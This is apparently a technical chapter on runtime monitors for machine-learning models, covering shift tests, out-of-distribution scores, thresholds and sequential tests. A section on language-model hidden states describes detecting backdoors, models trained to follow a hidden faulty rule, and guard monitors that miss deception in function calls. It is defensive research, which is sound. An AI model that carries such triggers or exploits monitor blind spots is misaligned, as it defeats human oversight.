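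In *Learning to Test*, Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) design their representation to detect failures instead of changes in general. They study physical systems such as pendulums and power grids. For a pendulum, the input is a set of starting conditions or outside forces, the outcome is its path over time, and a failure is a swing beyond a set angle. In use, the monitor receives only the inputs and must detect whether the failure rate exceeds a limit such as 10%.

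An encoder converts each input into one or more latent numbers between 0 and 1. During training, a second network reconstructs the observed path from these numbers, so the encoder has to retain information about the outcome. A penalty spreads the numbers evenly over their range, and reconstruction errors count more when they make a dangerous movement look less severe than it was.

The method depends on an assumption called class-conditional latent invariance. It states that the latent numbers have the same distribution among safe inputs before and after the shift, and likewise among failing inputs. Only the proportions of safe and failing inputs may change. If *R*₀ is the latent distribution of safe inputs, *R*₁ that of failing inputs, and *p* the failure rate, the overall latent distribution is

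*Q* = (1 − *p*)*R*₀ + *pR*₁.

This is the same argument as in black box shift detection, with "safe" and "failing" as the two classes. Suppose 5% of safe inputs and 85% of failing inputs have a latent number above 0.9. At a failure rate of 5%, 9% of all inputs are above 0.9. If the share in a new window is 17%, the failure rate *p* in that window satisfies 0.05 + 0.8*p* = 0.17, so *p* is 15%. The monitor can estimate this rate without observing any new outcomes.

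The practical test compares the window with a mixture whose failure rate is half the permitted limit, *α*. Under the assumption, the MMD between them is |*p* − *α*/2| times the MMD between *R*₀ and *R*₁. If the limit is 10%, the mixture has a failure rate of 5%. Any rate from 0% to 10% is within 5 percentage points of that, while a rate of 15% is 10 points away, so its MMD is twice the maximum allowed. To account for chance, Zheng and colleagues simulate windows with acceptable failure rates from labelled data and set the threshold so that at most about 10% of them trigger an alarm.

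The table compares the method with a test on the raw inputs, a classifier that predicts failures, and versions of the method that use only one part of its training. It shows the false-alarm rate and the share of unsafe shifts missed. The target false-alarm rate was 10%.

| Method | Mass on a spring | Pendulum | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on raw inputs | 100% / 47% | 100% / 0% | 1% / 18% |
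| Failure classifier | 17% / 0% | 83% / 56% | 100% / 0% |
| Reconstruction only | 100% / 54% | 0% / 100% | 11% / 0% |
| Even spread only | 100% / 0% | 13% / 90% | 12% / 71% |
| Full method | 14% / 0% | 13% / 2% | 10% / 1% |

The full method was the only one that performed well on all three systems. The test on raw inputs flagged every harmless shift in the two simulations, which is the main weakness the method aims to correct. On the power grid, reconstruction alone worked about as well as the full method. That experiment was relatively easy. It compared windows with no failures to windows with 20% failures, and the researchers changed only the proportions of safe and failing cases, so the invariance assumption was true by construction.

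In general, unlabelled data cannot show whether the assumption holds. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that behave identically on the original inputs but differently on new ones. The observed data are the same for both systems, but only one exceeds the failure limit. An engineer can allow for a small violation of the assumption by raising the threshold, but this makes a failure rate just above the limit harder to detect. The method also needs labelled examples of both safe and failing cases.

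Zheng and colleagues did not test image classifiers. An engineer could apply the idea to one by treating each wrong answer as a failure, but the assumption would then be that new errors have the same latent features as old ones. Fog can easily break this assumption by causing errors that look unlike any in the original data. SCUE relies on a similar assumption, which may be why it made more false rejections on unfamiliar corruptions.

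## Scoring a single input

A car may have to act on one traffic sign long before it has collected a window of a hundred images. A two-sample test is almost useless on a single input. The ECDF of a single value jumps from 0 to 1 at that value and contains no information about spread or correlation. Its KS distance from a reference sample is about 0.5 if the value lies in the middle of the reference values and 1 if it lies beyond either end. With 1,000 reference inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,001, or about 0.002. A monitor that tests 256 features separately needs a p-value of about 0.0002 or less under the Bonferroni correction, so no single input could trigger an alarm.

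A shifted input may look ordinary on its own. Suppose a shift raises a normally distributed score by half a standard deviation. A one-sided test at the 5% significance level detects the shift 13% of the time from one input, and more than 99.9% of the time from the mean of 100 inputs. Monitoring single inputs is therefore suited to detecting large deviations.

The usual replacement for the two-sample test is to compute one score for the input and rank it among the scores of reference inputs. If *r* of *n* reference inputs have scores at least as unusual, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1). For example, if 9 of 1,999 reference inputs have scores at least as unusual, the p-value is 10/2,000, or 0.005. This calculation requires no assumption about the shape of the score's distribution. However, the reference inputs should be separate from those used to fit the score, because a fitted distance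 is usually smaller for the inputs it was fitted to than for others.

### Five common scores

In the table, *z* stands for the logits, *p* for the softmax probabilities and *h* for the feature vector of the new input. The vector **μ***c* is the mean of the reference features in class *c*, **Σ** is a covariance matrix that all classes share, and *h*₍*k*₎ is the *k*-th closest reference feature vector. The temperature *T* is usually 1.

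| Score | Formula | Layer | Unusual inputs score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max *p*c | last, after softmax | low |
| Maximum logit | max *z*c | last, before softmax | low |
| Energy | −*T* log Σ exp(*z*c/*T*) | last, before softmax | high |
| Mahalanobis distance | min √((*h* − **μ***c*)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (*h* − **μ***c*)) | usually penultimate | high |
| Distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour | ‖*h* − *h*₍*k*₎‖ | usually penultimate | high |

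The sign of the energy score varies between papers. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) defines energy as in the table, while *MM++* (2026) omits the minus sign, so familiar inputs score high. An engineer who takes the formula from one paper and the rule for whether high or low scores trigger an alarm from the other will flag the wrong inputs.

The first three scores are closely related. With *T* = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the energy is −4.17, so the sum is 4 − 4.17 = −0.17. Exponentiating this gives 0.844, the probability from the earlier example.

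The two distances need stored reference data. The neighbour method uses the distance to the *k*-th neighbour instead of the nearest one, so that a single outlying reference point can't give an unusual input a small distance. It makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but it has to store the reference features, which is about two billion numbers for a million images and the 2,048 penultimate features of a ResNet-50. With 1,000 classes, the Mahalanobis distance needs only the class means and one matrix, about six million numbers.

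Either distance can be computed on a layer other than the penultimate one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) measures the neighbour distance between logit vectors. In one example, the network classifies an MNIST image as a 2. The logit for 2 is fairly normal, so the maximum logit alone would not show that the image is unusual, but the combination of logits for 0, 2 and 8 is rare among the reference 2s.

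Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues used a simpler monitor to compare layers in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. For each class, it records the mean and standard deviation of every neuron, then counts how many neurons fall within two standard deviations of their means for the predicted class. On MNIST, with some digits left out of training, the monitor detected 44.6% of these from the fifth layer and 73.5% from the eighth, which is closer to the output. Using layers five to eight together raised this to 80.0%, with 9.8% of alarms false. Arnal and colleagues found that earlier layers worked better for detecting noise, blur and geometric changes in windows of images, so the best layer may depend on the kind of shift.

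### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from a mean, relative to the normal variation in that direction. Suppose a class has two uncorrelated features with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are

√(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4.

The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable. The second is four standard deviations away and should be flagged. Some papers, including *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), leave out the square root, which would give 1 and 16. The ranking stays the same, but thresholds from the two versions are not interchangeable.

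The inverse covariance matrix also accounts for correlation. If two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8, they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) is then at a distance of 1.05 from the mean and the point (1, −1) at a distance of 3.16, although each feature is one standard deviation from its own mean at both points.

The standard method measures the distance from an input's features to each class mean and takes the smallest, because a classifier's features form a cluster for each class. If it used a single overall mean, a point halfway between two clusters would be close to that mean but far from all real data. The method pools the classes to estimate the covariance matrix **Σ**, because few classes have enough examples to estimate a large matrix of their own.

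Directions with very little variance can make the distance unstable. If the true variance in one direction is 0.0001 but the estimate is 0.00001, that direction counts ten times too much. *CORE* (2026) calls this kind of problem in high dimensions covariance collapse. A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of **Σ** before inverting it. With a constant of 0.001, the two variances become 0.0011 and 0.00101, and the error almost disappears. The neighbour distance has a different problem in high dimensions, which *CORE* calls hubness. A few reference points become near neighbours of many others and can make foreign inputs appear close to familiar data.

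### How the Gaussian assumption fails

The method models each class's features as a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. Under that model, a large distance corresponds exactly to a low probability density, as *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains. The squared distance for *q* features also follows a chi-squared distribution with *q* degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value without ranking the distance against reference scores.

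Real features may not cluster around their class mean, and Mahalanobis distance can then make an unusual input look familiar. Suppose the reference features of a class lie evenly around a circle of radius 3. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so an input there has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the most familiar score possible. But its nearest-neighbour distance is 3, because it is that far from every reference point.

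A second assumption is that all classes share the same covariance. Take two equally common classes, far apart, whose variances in one feature are 1 and 9. The pooled variance is 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the tight class is four of that class's standard deviations away, but its score is 4/√5, or 1.79. An ordinary member of the loose class, 6 units from its mean, scores 2.68. A threshold between the two scores would flag the ordinary member and miss the input that is far from the tight class.

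Müller and Hein found both kinds of failure in large image classifiers. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian, and their variances differed considerably between classes. The length of the feature vector also varied widely, and inputs with short vectors got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Black or single-coloured images tend to produce weak activations and short vectors, so the detector treated them as normal. It failed 10 of 17 tests on simple synthetic images like these.

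Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before estimating the means and the covariance. This halved the mismatch between class variances in SwinV2-B, and the detector then passed all 17 tests. Scaling discards any useful signal in the length, but it still improved detection for most of the networks tested.

### Predicting misclassification from activations

The same distance can also be used to predict errors, which is a different task from finding foreign inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that many scores that beat the maximum softmax probability at finding foreign inputs are worse than it at separating right answers from wrong ones.

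*SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024) treats the values at any layer as a draw from a multivariate distribution. For each class, it fits that distribution only to training images that the network classified correctly. It then computes a p-value for the hypothesis that a new input belongs to the distribution of its predicted class. It uses the values before the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, because the values after it pile up at 0 and look less Gaussian.

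In a test on a small network that was 98% accurate on MNIST, the method flagged 117 of the network's 196 errors (60%) among 10,000 test images. It also flagged 526 of the correct answers. That is only 5.4% of them, but it means 82% of the alarms were false.

Those results used a significance level of 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which Johnsen and Remonato chose because it worked best on the test images. At the ordinary level of 0.05, the chi-squared p-values flagged 23% of correct answers instead of the expected 5%, so the Gaussian model fit the data badly. Ranking each distance against those of the training images instead flagged about 5% of correct answers and 57% of errors at the 0.05 level, nearly matching the earlier results without any tuning.

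The penultimate layer alone did as well as the best combination of p-values from several layers, and joining all the layers into one vector did worse. On CIFAR-10, where the same kind of network was only 49% accurate, the monitor was close to random guessing because the features of correct and incorrect predictions overlapped. The study lacks a comparison with the network's own confidence, so it is unclear how much the distance adds.

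In *SENA* (2023), Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues compared a distance-based monitor with confidence scores. Their monitor averages the Euclidean distance from a new input's penultimate activations to stored activations of correctly classified training images. Across 16 tests with unfamiliar classes, it tied for the best average rank among five monitors, at 1.5, while energy averaged 3.2, the maximum logit 3.7 and the maximum softmax probability 4. Every monitor's threshold had to be set from training data, where a network makes few mistakes and is often overconfident, and this may have hurt the confidence scores most.

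### Aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz evaluated window tests and single-input scores on the same shifts. They trained ImageNet-pretrained networks for ten more epochs on RESISC45, one of three collections of aerial photographs they used. On UC Merced, the harder of the other two, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.21% to 84.37%. On AID, ResNet-18 lost 9.3 percentage points, ResNet-50 lost 6.7 and the transformer ViT-B/16 lost 4.6.

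The window tests, on 16, 32 or 64 images at a time, used two open-source libraries, Alibi Detect and NannyML. With ResNet-18 on UC Merced, the Cramér-von Mises test flagged a high share of shifted windows even at 16 images. The Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, flagged few of the small windows but a larger share of the bigger ones. The same detector could behave differently with another network or image collection. These detection rates count only shifted windows, so a detector that raised an alarm every time would score 100%.

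The single-input scores came from a third library, PyTorch-OOD. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on UC Merced. FPR95 is the share of one group of images that the score gets wrong when the threshold is set so that it gets 95% of the other group right.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.724 | 83.0% | 0.25 ms |
| Maximum logit | 0.726 | 83.4% | 0.15 ms |
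| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 85.4% | 3.71 ms |
| NCI | 0.726 | 88.0% | 0.67 ms |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 83.9% | 0.69 ms |
| ASH | 0.713 | 84.5% | 0.99 ms |

NCI is another feature-based score. ReAct caps unusually large penultimate activations before computing the logits, and ASH also reshapes the activations.

The Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC but the second-worst FPR95, and it took 15 times as long as the maximum softmax probability. None of the six scores is good enough to act on alone, because a threshold that correctly identifies 95% of one group misidentifies more than four-fifths of the other. This may be partly because many of the shifted photographs resemble the training photographs. ResNet-18 still classified 84% of the shifted photographs correctly, and the AUROC measures only how well a score separates the two groups, not how well it separates right answers from wrong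 ones.

Almansour and Tonguz timed the detectors on an NVIDIA T4 graphics card, excluding the time to run the network and extract the features. Among the window tests, KS was faster in Alibi Detect than in NannyML, and Alibi Detect's MMD and LSDD tests were faster still because they used the graphics card. The times also exclude the wait for a window to fill. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs over a minute to collect 64, so even the slowest single-input score is available far sooner.

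The paper lists several limitations. It covers only three libraries and some of the methods in each. The collections also differ in several ways at once, including location and equipment, so the results don't show which difference caused a loss of accuracy or an alarm.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

In larger comparisons, the Mahalanobis family of scores does better on average, but the best score varies with the network. Müller and Hein compared scores on 44 ImageNet classifiers and five collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted as normal when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

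| Score | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, contrastive training | SwinV2-B | Average of 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 72.0 | 54.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Maximum logit | 75.8 | 48.4 | 35.3 | 49.0 |
| Energy | 95.9 | 47.3 | 35.5 | 53.0 |
| *k*-th nearest neighbour | 67.8 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 48.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5 | 95.5 | 41.6 | 42.5 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 52.0 | 44.5 | 26.7 | 34.9 |

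The plain Mahalanobis distance was the best of these scores on one ResNet-50 and by far the worst on another that differed only in its weights. On 30 of the 44 networks, Mahalanobis++ was the best of all the methods compared. It made results slightly worse on three networks, two of which already had well-behaved feature lengths.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. No detector was best for all of the networks. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to a point, then got worse as more advanced training methods raised accuracy further. An engineer who retrains a network to make it more accurate should therefore test the detector again.

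The test data matter just as much. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors in 17 domains, and the Mahalanobis distance had the best average but failed almost completely on ImageNet. Benchmarks also contain mislabelled images, including one supposedly foreign image that was a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that cleaning 11 standard collections lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so nearly half of the apparent failures came from errors in the collections.

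The task is still hard with clean data. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* builds its test from images in the ImageNet validation set. A Mahalanobis-type score was the best of 21 detectors, or within 2.3 points of the best, on every network. Yet the lowest FPR95 any detector reached was 64.4%.

Combining scores can produce misleading gains. Some methods use examples of foreign images to learn how much weight to give each layer or score. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) fitted such combinations on some foreign collections and tested them on one not used for fitting. More elaborate combinations improved the usual reported results but not the results on the new collection. Testing on new images from a collection used for fitting does not reveal this problem, because the combination may have learned to recognise that collection. Choosing a single constant on a benchmark's designated validation collection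 did not inflate the results in this way.

### Hidden states of language models

A language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. An engineer can score hidden states in the same way as the features of an image classifier. Choosing a layer is harder, because the useful signal can be in different layers in different models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and found the signal in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2. Its monitor therefore covers all layers. It takes the change in the last token's vector from each layer to the next and computes a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations.

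**Mechanistic anomaly detection** uses such scores to find cases where a model reaches its answer by an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a test in which researchers train a model to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. They fit the detector only on easy Alice questions, then check whether it can tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones.

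Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could succeed just by recognising the name Alice or Bob. They replaced each name with a set of 16 names and used different names for fitting and testing. In a comparison with Mistral 7B, this made the task harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset but one.

On the new version, the Mahalanobis distance on hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely by task. The detectors were usually excellent on arithmetic. On judging a text's sentiment, their average AUROC was no better than chance (0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama), although Llama had clearly learned the two behaviours.

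More sophisticated detectors gave similar results. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, gave results that correlated at 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, calls the results discouraging in its *mad research update 2*. It reports that two learned representations of the hidden states, a normalising flow and a sparse autoencoder, performed much like the plain Mahalanobis distance.

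Text length can make a weak score look strong. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) adapted a published score to separate spam from ordinary messages using the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B, and obtained an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC fell to 0.530 when the comparison was limited to messages of similar length. The score had mostly measured length, which a monitor could measure without a neural network.

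A distance score can even rank inputs backwards, giving shifted inputs lower distances than reference inputs. Saghir's distance score had an AUROC of 0.444 for detecting hateful tweets when non-hateful tweets were the reference and length was held roughly constant. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features, so the features contained information useful for separating the two groups. The hateful tweets were centred further from the reference mean but clustered more tightly, and the average squared distance depends on both.

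Suppose one feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on reference inputs, and mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 on new inputs. The average squared distance from the reference mean is 1 for reference inputs and 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5 for new ones. If both distributions are normal, the distance has an AUROC of about 0.41. Reversing the score would help here but make it worse at detecting spam, which was more spread out than ordinary messages. Without labelled examples, an engineer cannot know which case applies.

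The reversal also appeared in separate tests on toxic comments and ironic tweets, with AUROCs of 0.467 and 0.435. In ten other comparisons, the score was above chance in five and inconclusive in the other five, so the reversal is not a general rule. The models used by Saghir and by Johnston and colleagues had at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

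Distances may be more useful as a supplement to a trained monitor. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues started with guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful behaviour. They restricted the training data so that seven test sets contained kinds of failure the guards had not seen. They then added two detectors, a Mahalanobis distance on the guard's activations and perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. With both added, the share of failures caught rose by 7 percentage points on average and improved on every test set but one. On some sets, including insecure code and deception in function calls, every method caught less than 20% of the failures.

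## Setting the window size and the alarm threshold

Small shifts can only be detected in a group of inputs, so an engineer has to decide how many inputs to collect (the window size) and how large a difference should trigger an alarm (the threshold). A larger window can reveal a smaller shift but takes longer to fill. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but also lowers the power to detect real shifts, and regaining that power requires a larger window.

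### A power calculation

Suppose a network's top-class probability averages 0.90 on a large reference sample, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and blur lowers the average to 0.86. The monitor averages the top-class probability over each window and runs a one-sided test at the 5% level. The mean of *n* independent values has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*, so the alarm threshold is 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.15/√*n*. About 5% of unshifted windows have a mean below this threshold.

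| | 25 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the window's mean | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Alarm if the mean is below | 0.851 | 0.875 |
| Power to detect a fall of 0.04 | 38% | 85% |
| Fall that the test detects 80% of the time | 0.075 | 0.037 |

With 25 images, the threshold is lower than the new average of 0.86, so the monitor misses most shifted windows. To choose a window size directly, an engineer can use

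*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the smallest fall worth detecting, and 0.842 is the value for 80% power. A fall of 0.04 needs 87 images and a fall of 0.02 needs 348, because halving the shift quadruples the window.

The formula assumes that window means are roughly normal and that the reference mean is known exactly. The first assumption is doubtful for small windows because top-class probabilities cluster near 1. A small reference sample violates the second, and with only 100 reference images, the power of the 100-image window drops from 85% to 60%.

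The smaller window can be slower to detect a small shift. It runs four times as many tests, so it needs a significance level of 1.25% instead of 5% to give the same number of false alarms per thousand images. At that level, its power to detect the fall of 0.04 is 18%, and detection takes an average of 137 images, compared with 118 for the larger window. For a fall of 0.12, the smaller window takes an average of 26 images and the larger takes 100. An engineer concerned about both small and large shifts can run both windows and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

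### "Keep your Distance"

Farhad and colleagues wrote *Keep your Distance* because SafeML came with no method for choosing the window size and the distance threshold. They set the window size with a power analysis, which works out how many samples a test needs to detect an effect of a given size. Their measure of effect size was Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by their common standard deviation. (The fall from 0.90 to 0.86 has a *d* of 0.27.)

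The researchers collected data in the driving simulator CARLA with three driver profiles. The safe driver stayed 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, the moderate driver ignored half of the signs, and the dangerous driver drove 30% above the limit and ignored them all. According to the power analysis, no profile needed more than 91 samples. The researchers multiplied this by 1.3 as a safety margin and chose 120 frames, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. They do not give the significance level or the power they aimed for. With a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, 91 samples per group would correspond to a *d* of about 0.42.

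Farhad and colleagues calculated the effect size between the training and test sets, but a power analysis should start from the smallest shift that matters in use. If the two sets come from the same source, their difference is close to zero and the formula gives a very large window. If they differ a lot, the window will be too small to reliably detect subtler shifts. Cohen's *d* also compares only means, while SafeML's distances compare whole distributions and may need a different number of samples.

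For the distance threshold, they used the classifier's mistakes:

1. Classify the test set and separate the misclassified samples from the rest.
2. Measure the distance between the misclassified samples and a random subset of the training data.
3. Use this distance as the initial threshold.
4. Raise the threshold in steps of 0.1 standard deviations and record how many good and bad batches exceed it at each step.
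5. Choose the step with the best balance between the two.

A good batch had 96 correct frames out of 120 (80% accuracy), and a bad batch had none. The evaluation therefore provides little evidence about a batch with 50% accuracy, which is a more likely failure in practice.

With the moderate driver, the researchers found a suitable threshold for every distance except KS. With the dangerous driver, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse. Results were similar in two other simulated towns. The researchers also tested a traffic-sign network, but it was 99.73% accurate and made few mistakes to detect. They therefore excluded one class of sign and treated it as unfamiliar, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. A suitable threshold then completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But most of the errors were signs from the excluded class, so this experiment mainly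 shows that the distance can detect a new class.

Chance may explain the trouble with KS. Farhad and colleagues report an initial KS threshold of 0.087, but 120 values drawn independently from the reference distribution have an average KS distance of about 0.08 from it. Many ordinary batches would therefore come close to the threshold or exceed it. The initial Cramér-von Mises threshold was 388, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes over the whole test set had an average distance of 5,743. The Cramér-von Mises distance is a sum that grows with the number of values, so a threshold derived for one window size is wrong for another.

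Deriving the threshold from misclassified data also doesn't control the false-alarm rate. A safer method is to set the threshold from windows of trusted data, as DriftLens does, and then test on windows with errors to see how many of them the monitor would catch.

### What repeated testing does

A test at the 5% significance level, run once a minute, raises about 72 false alarms a day. If the windows are independent, the first false alarm comes after 20 minutes on average, and the probability of an hour without one is less than 5%.

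Testing several quantities at once also raises the false-alarm rate. The traffic-sign monitor of Arshadizadeh and colleagues runs three colour-channel tests at 1% each, so its false-alarm rate can be as high as 3%, or nine false alarms a day for a car that passes 300 signs. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor compares the pixel values of a single image with those of training images, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. The monitor flagged eight of the ten example cases that the researchers list, including two that the network had classified correctly. They regard such false alarms as harmless because the car only switches to a more cautious driving mode, but that is harder to accept if it happens many times a day.

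SafeML's rule of collecting more data when the distance is slightly too large also raises the false-alarm rate, because each extra test of the growing sample is another chance of a false alarm. For an ordinary two-sided test of a mean at the 5% level, testing ten times at evenly spaced sample sizes raises the rate to about 19%.

ADWIN, a well-known detector that adjusts its own window size, limits the probability of a false alarm within a single window. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that this guarantee does not extend to the whole stream, because the number of implicit tests keeps growing.

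### False-alarm budgets

One remedy is to start with the number of false alarms that responders can tolerate. If they accept one a month from a monitor that tests once a minute, each test needs a significance level of 1/43,200, or about 0.00002. A test on the 100-image window would then detect the fall from 0.90 to 0.86 only 8% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take 340 images instead of 87. A permutation test would need at least 43,199 random splits to produce a p-value that small.

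This budget controls the average time between false alarms (the average run length), but a false alarm will still happen eventually. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) aim for a stricter guarantee that limits the probability of the monitor ever raising a false alarm.

A simple way to obtain the stricter guarantee is to give the *k*-th test a level of 0.05/(*k*(*k*+1)). However many tests the monitor runs, these levels never add up to more than 0.05. But they shrink quickly, and after a day of testing once a minute the level is about 2 in 100 million. Some loss of sensitivity over time is unavoidable under the stricter guarantee, since Liu and colleagues prove that every detector's delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift.

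An organisation that runs many monitors at once, for example one for each patient group, may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control this share, the false discovery rate, as results arrive.

### A sequential test, step by step

A sequential test accumulates evidence from one input to the next and remains valid however often the monitor checks it. Statisticians describe the evidence as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each new score before it arrives. As long as nothing has changed, the odds are fair and the gambler cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* is then at most *α*. With *α* = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

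Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, base the bets on how new scores rank among a fixed reference sample. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as the entropy of the softmax probabilities, before looking at the reference data. Compute it for *n* reference inputs. These values divide the number line into *n* + 1 slots.
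2. Set the wealth to 1 and the bet *λ* to 0.
3. Before the *t*-th new input, calculate the probability of each slot if nothing has changed. For slot *j* it is (1 + *N*ⱼ)/(*n* + *t*), where *N*ⱼ is the number of earlier new scores in that slot.
4. Find the new score's position, which is the share of reference scores that are no larger. Subtract the position expected from the probabilities in step 3. The result is the payoff *Z*.
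5. Multiply the wealth by 1 + *λZ*, and raise an alarm if it has reached 1/*α*.
6. Update *λ* for the next input. Positive payoffs push it up and negative ones push it down, within limits that keep the wealth positive. Return to step 3.

Suppose the reference entropies are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and every new image has an entropy above 0.7. The first new score has position 1, the expected position is 0.5, and *Z* is 0.5. The wealth stays at 1 because the first bet is 0, but the update raises *λ* to its upper limit of 1. Before the second image, the top slot has a probability of 2/6 and the other four have 1/6 each. The expected position is now 0.583, *Z* is 0.417, and the wealth rises to 1.417. After the third image, the wealth is 1.92.

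The payoffs shrink because four reference images are weak evidence of what is normal. Each new high score makes it more plausible that the reference sample happened to lack high values. The alarm comes at the 19th image, whereas with 1,000 reference images it would come at the ninth.

Kuang and Xia tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, using the softmax entropy of a ResNet-20. With 20, 30 and 50 reference images, it detected 80% of the shifts within 28, 23 and 20 new images, respectively. An older test that adds every new image to the reference sample needed 176, 61 and 40. After a shift, the older test compares shifted images with a reference sample that also contains shifted images, which weakens the evidence of a shift.

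Ranking by position works only if scores tend to rise or fall. If they spread out equally in both directions, the payoffs cancel. Kuang and Xia therefore offer a second version that bets on the distance from the reference median, and a combined version that splits the starting money equally between the two. On the corrupted images, the combined version needed 40, 28 and 26 images.

A small reference sample also limits how often any such test can detect a shift. Suppose the scores are normal and shift by half a standard deviation. With 20 reference inputs, Kuang and Xia's bound implies that no test with the same guarantee for every distribution can detect the shift more than 72% of the time, even if it runs forever. With 100 reference inputs, the limit is above 99.9%.

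Some sequential tests are slow to detect late shifts because they lose money on small bets while the data are normal and have to win it back after the shift. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many gamblers who each start betting at a different time, so one of them starts just after the shift with no losses to recover. In an experiment with 1,000 reference images, a vision transformer processed 8,000 clean ImageNet images before severe corruption began. The median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for an earlier test that used one gambler. The exact calculation's memory use grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a monitor that scores an image every second would need periodic restarts, and each restart uses a new share of the false-alarm budget.

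Neither paper compares its method with the other's. Kuang and Xia's method is easier to implement and works with few reference images. Liu and colleagues' method is designed for a system that may run normally for a long time. Sequential tests can also track error rates when labels are available.

### Neighbouring frames are not independent

All of these calculations assume independent inputs, but a video contains many nearly identical frames. Suppose the correlation between the scores of neighbouring frames is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further frame. The mean score of 120 frames then varies as much as the mean score of about seven independent images. A one-sided test that treats the frames as independent has a false-alarm rate of about 35% instead of the intended 5%. Farhad and colleagues' four-second batches could have this problem.

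Sequential tests based on betting do not solve the problem of dependence over time, because their odds are fair only if the scores are independent or at least exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. If one unusual frame makes the next more likely to be unusual, the test can accumulate evidence of a shift even though nothing has changed. Dolin and colleagues consider exchangeability a fragile assumption in hospitals, where data from the same site, period or treatment are correlated. Their own tests assume independence within each window, and they leave dependence over time to future work.

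*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that overlap and a model's continual adaptation to new data can make a monitor's scores more dependent on one another. It uses the Ljung-Box test, which checks whether values in a series are correlated with earlier ones. An engineer can run this test on scores from normal operation before relying on any p-value.

**Thinning** is the simplest remedy. If the monitor keeps one frame per second from a 30-frame-per-second video, the correlation in the example drops from 0.9 to about 0.04. For traffic signs, keeping one score per sign is better, because a car waiting at a junction may film the same sign for a minute. Thinning also suits sequential tests, which process inputs one at a time.

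**Block resampling** keeps all the frames. To find out how large distances can get by chance, the engineer draws stretches of consecutive frames from trusted recordings, each as long as the monitor's window, and sets the threshold from their distances to the reference sample. Windows made of individually shuffled frames would make the threshold too low, because they vary less than real windows do.

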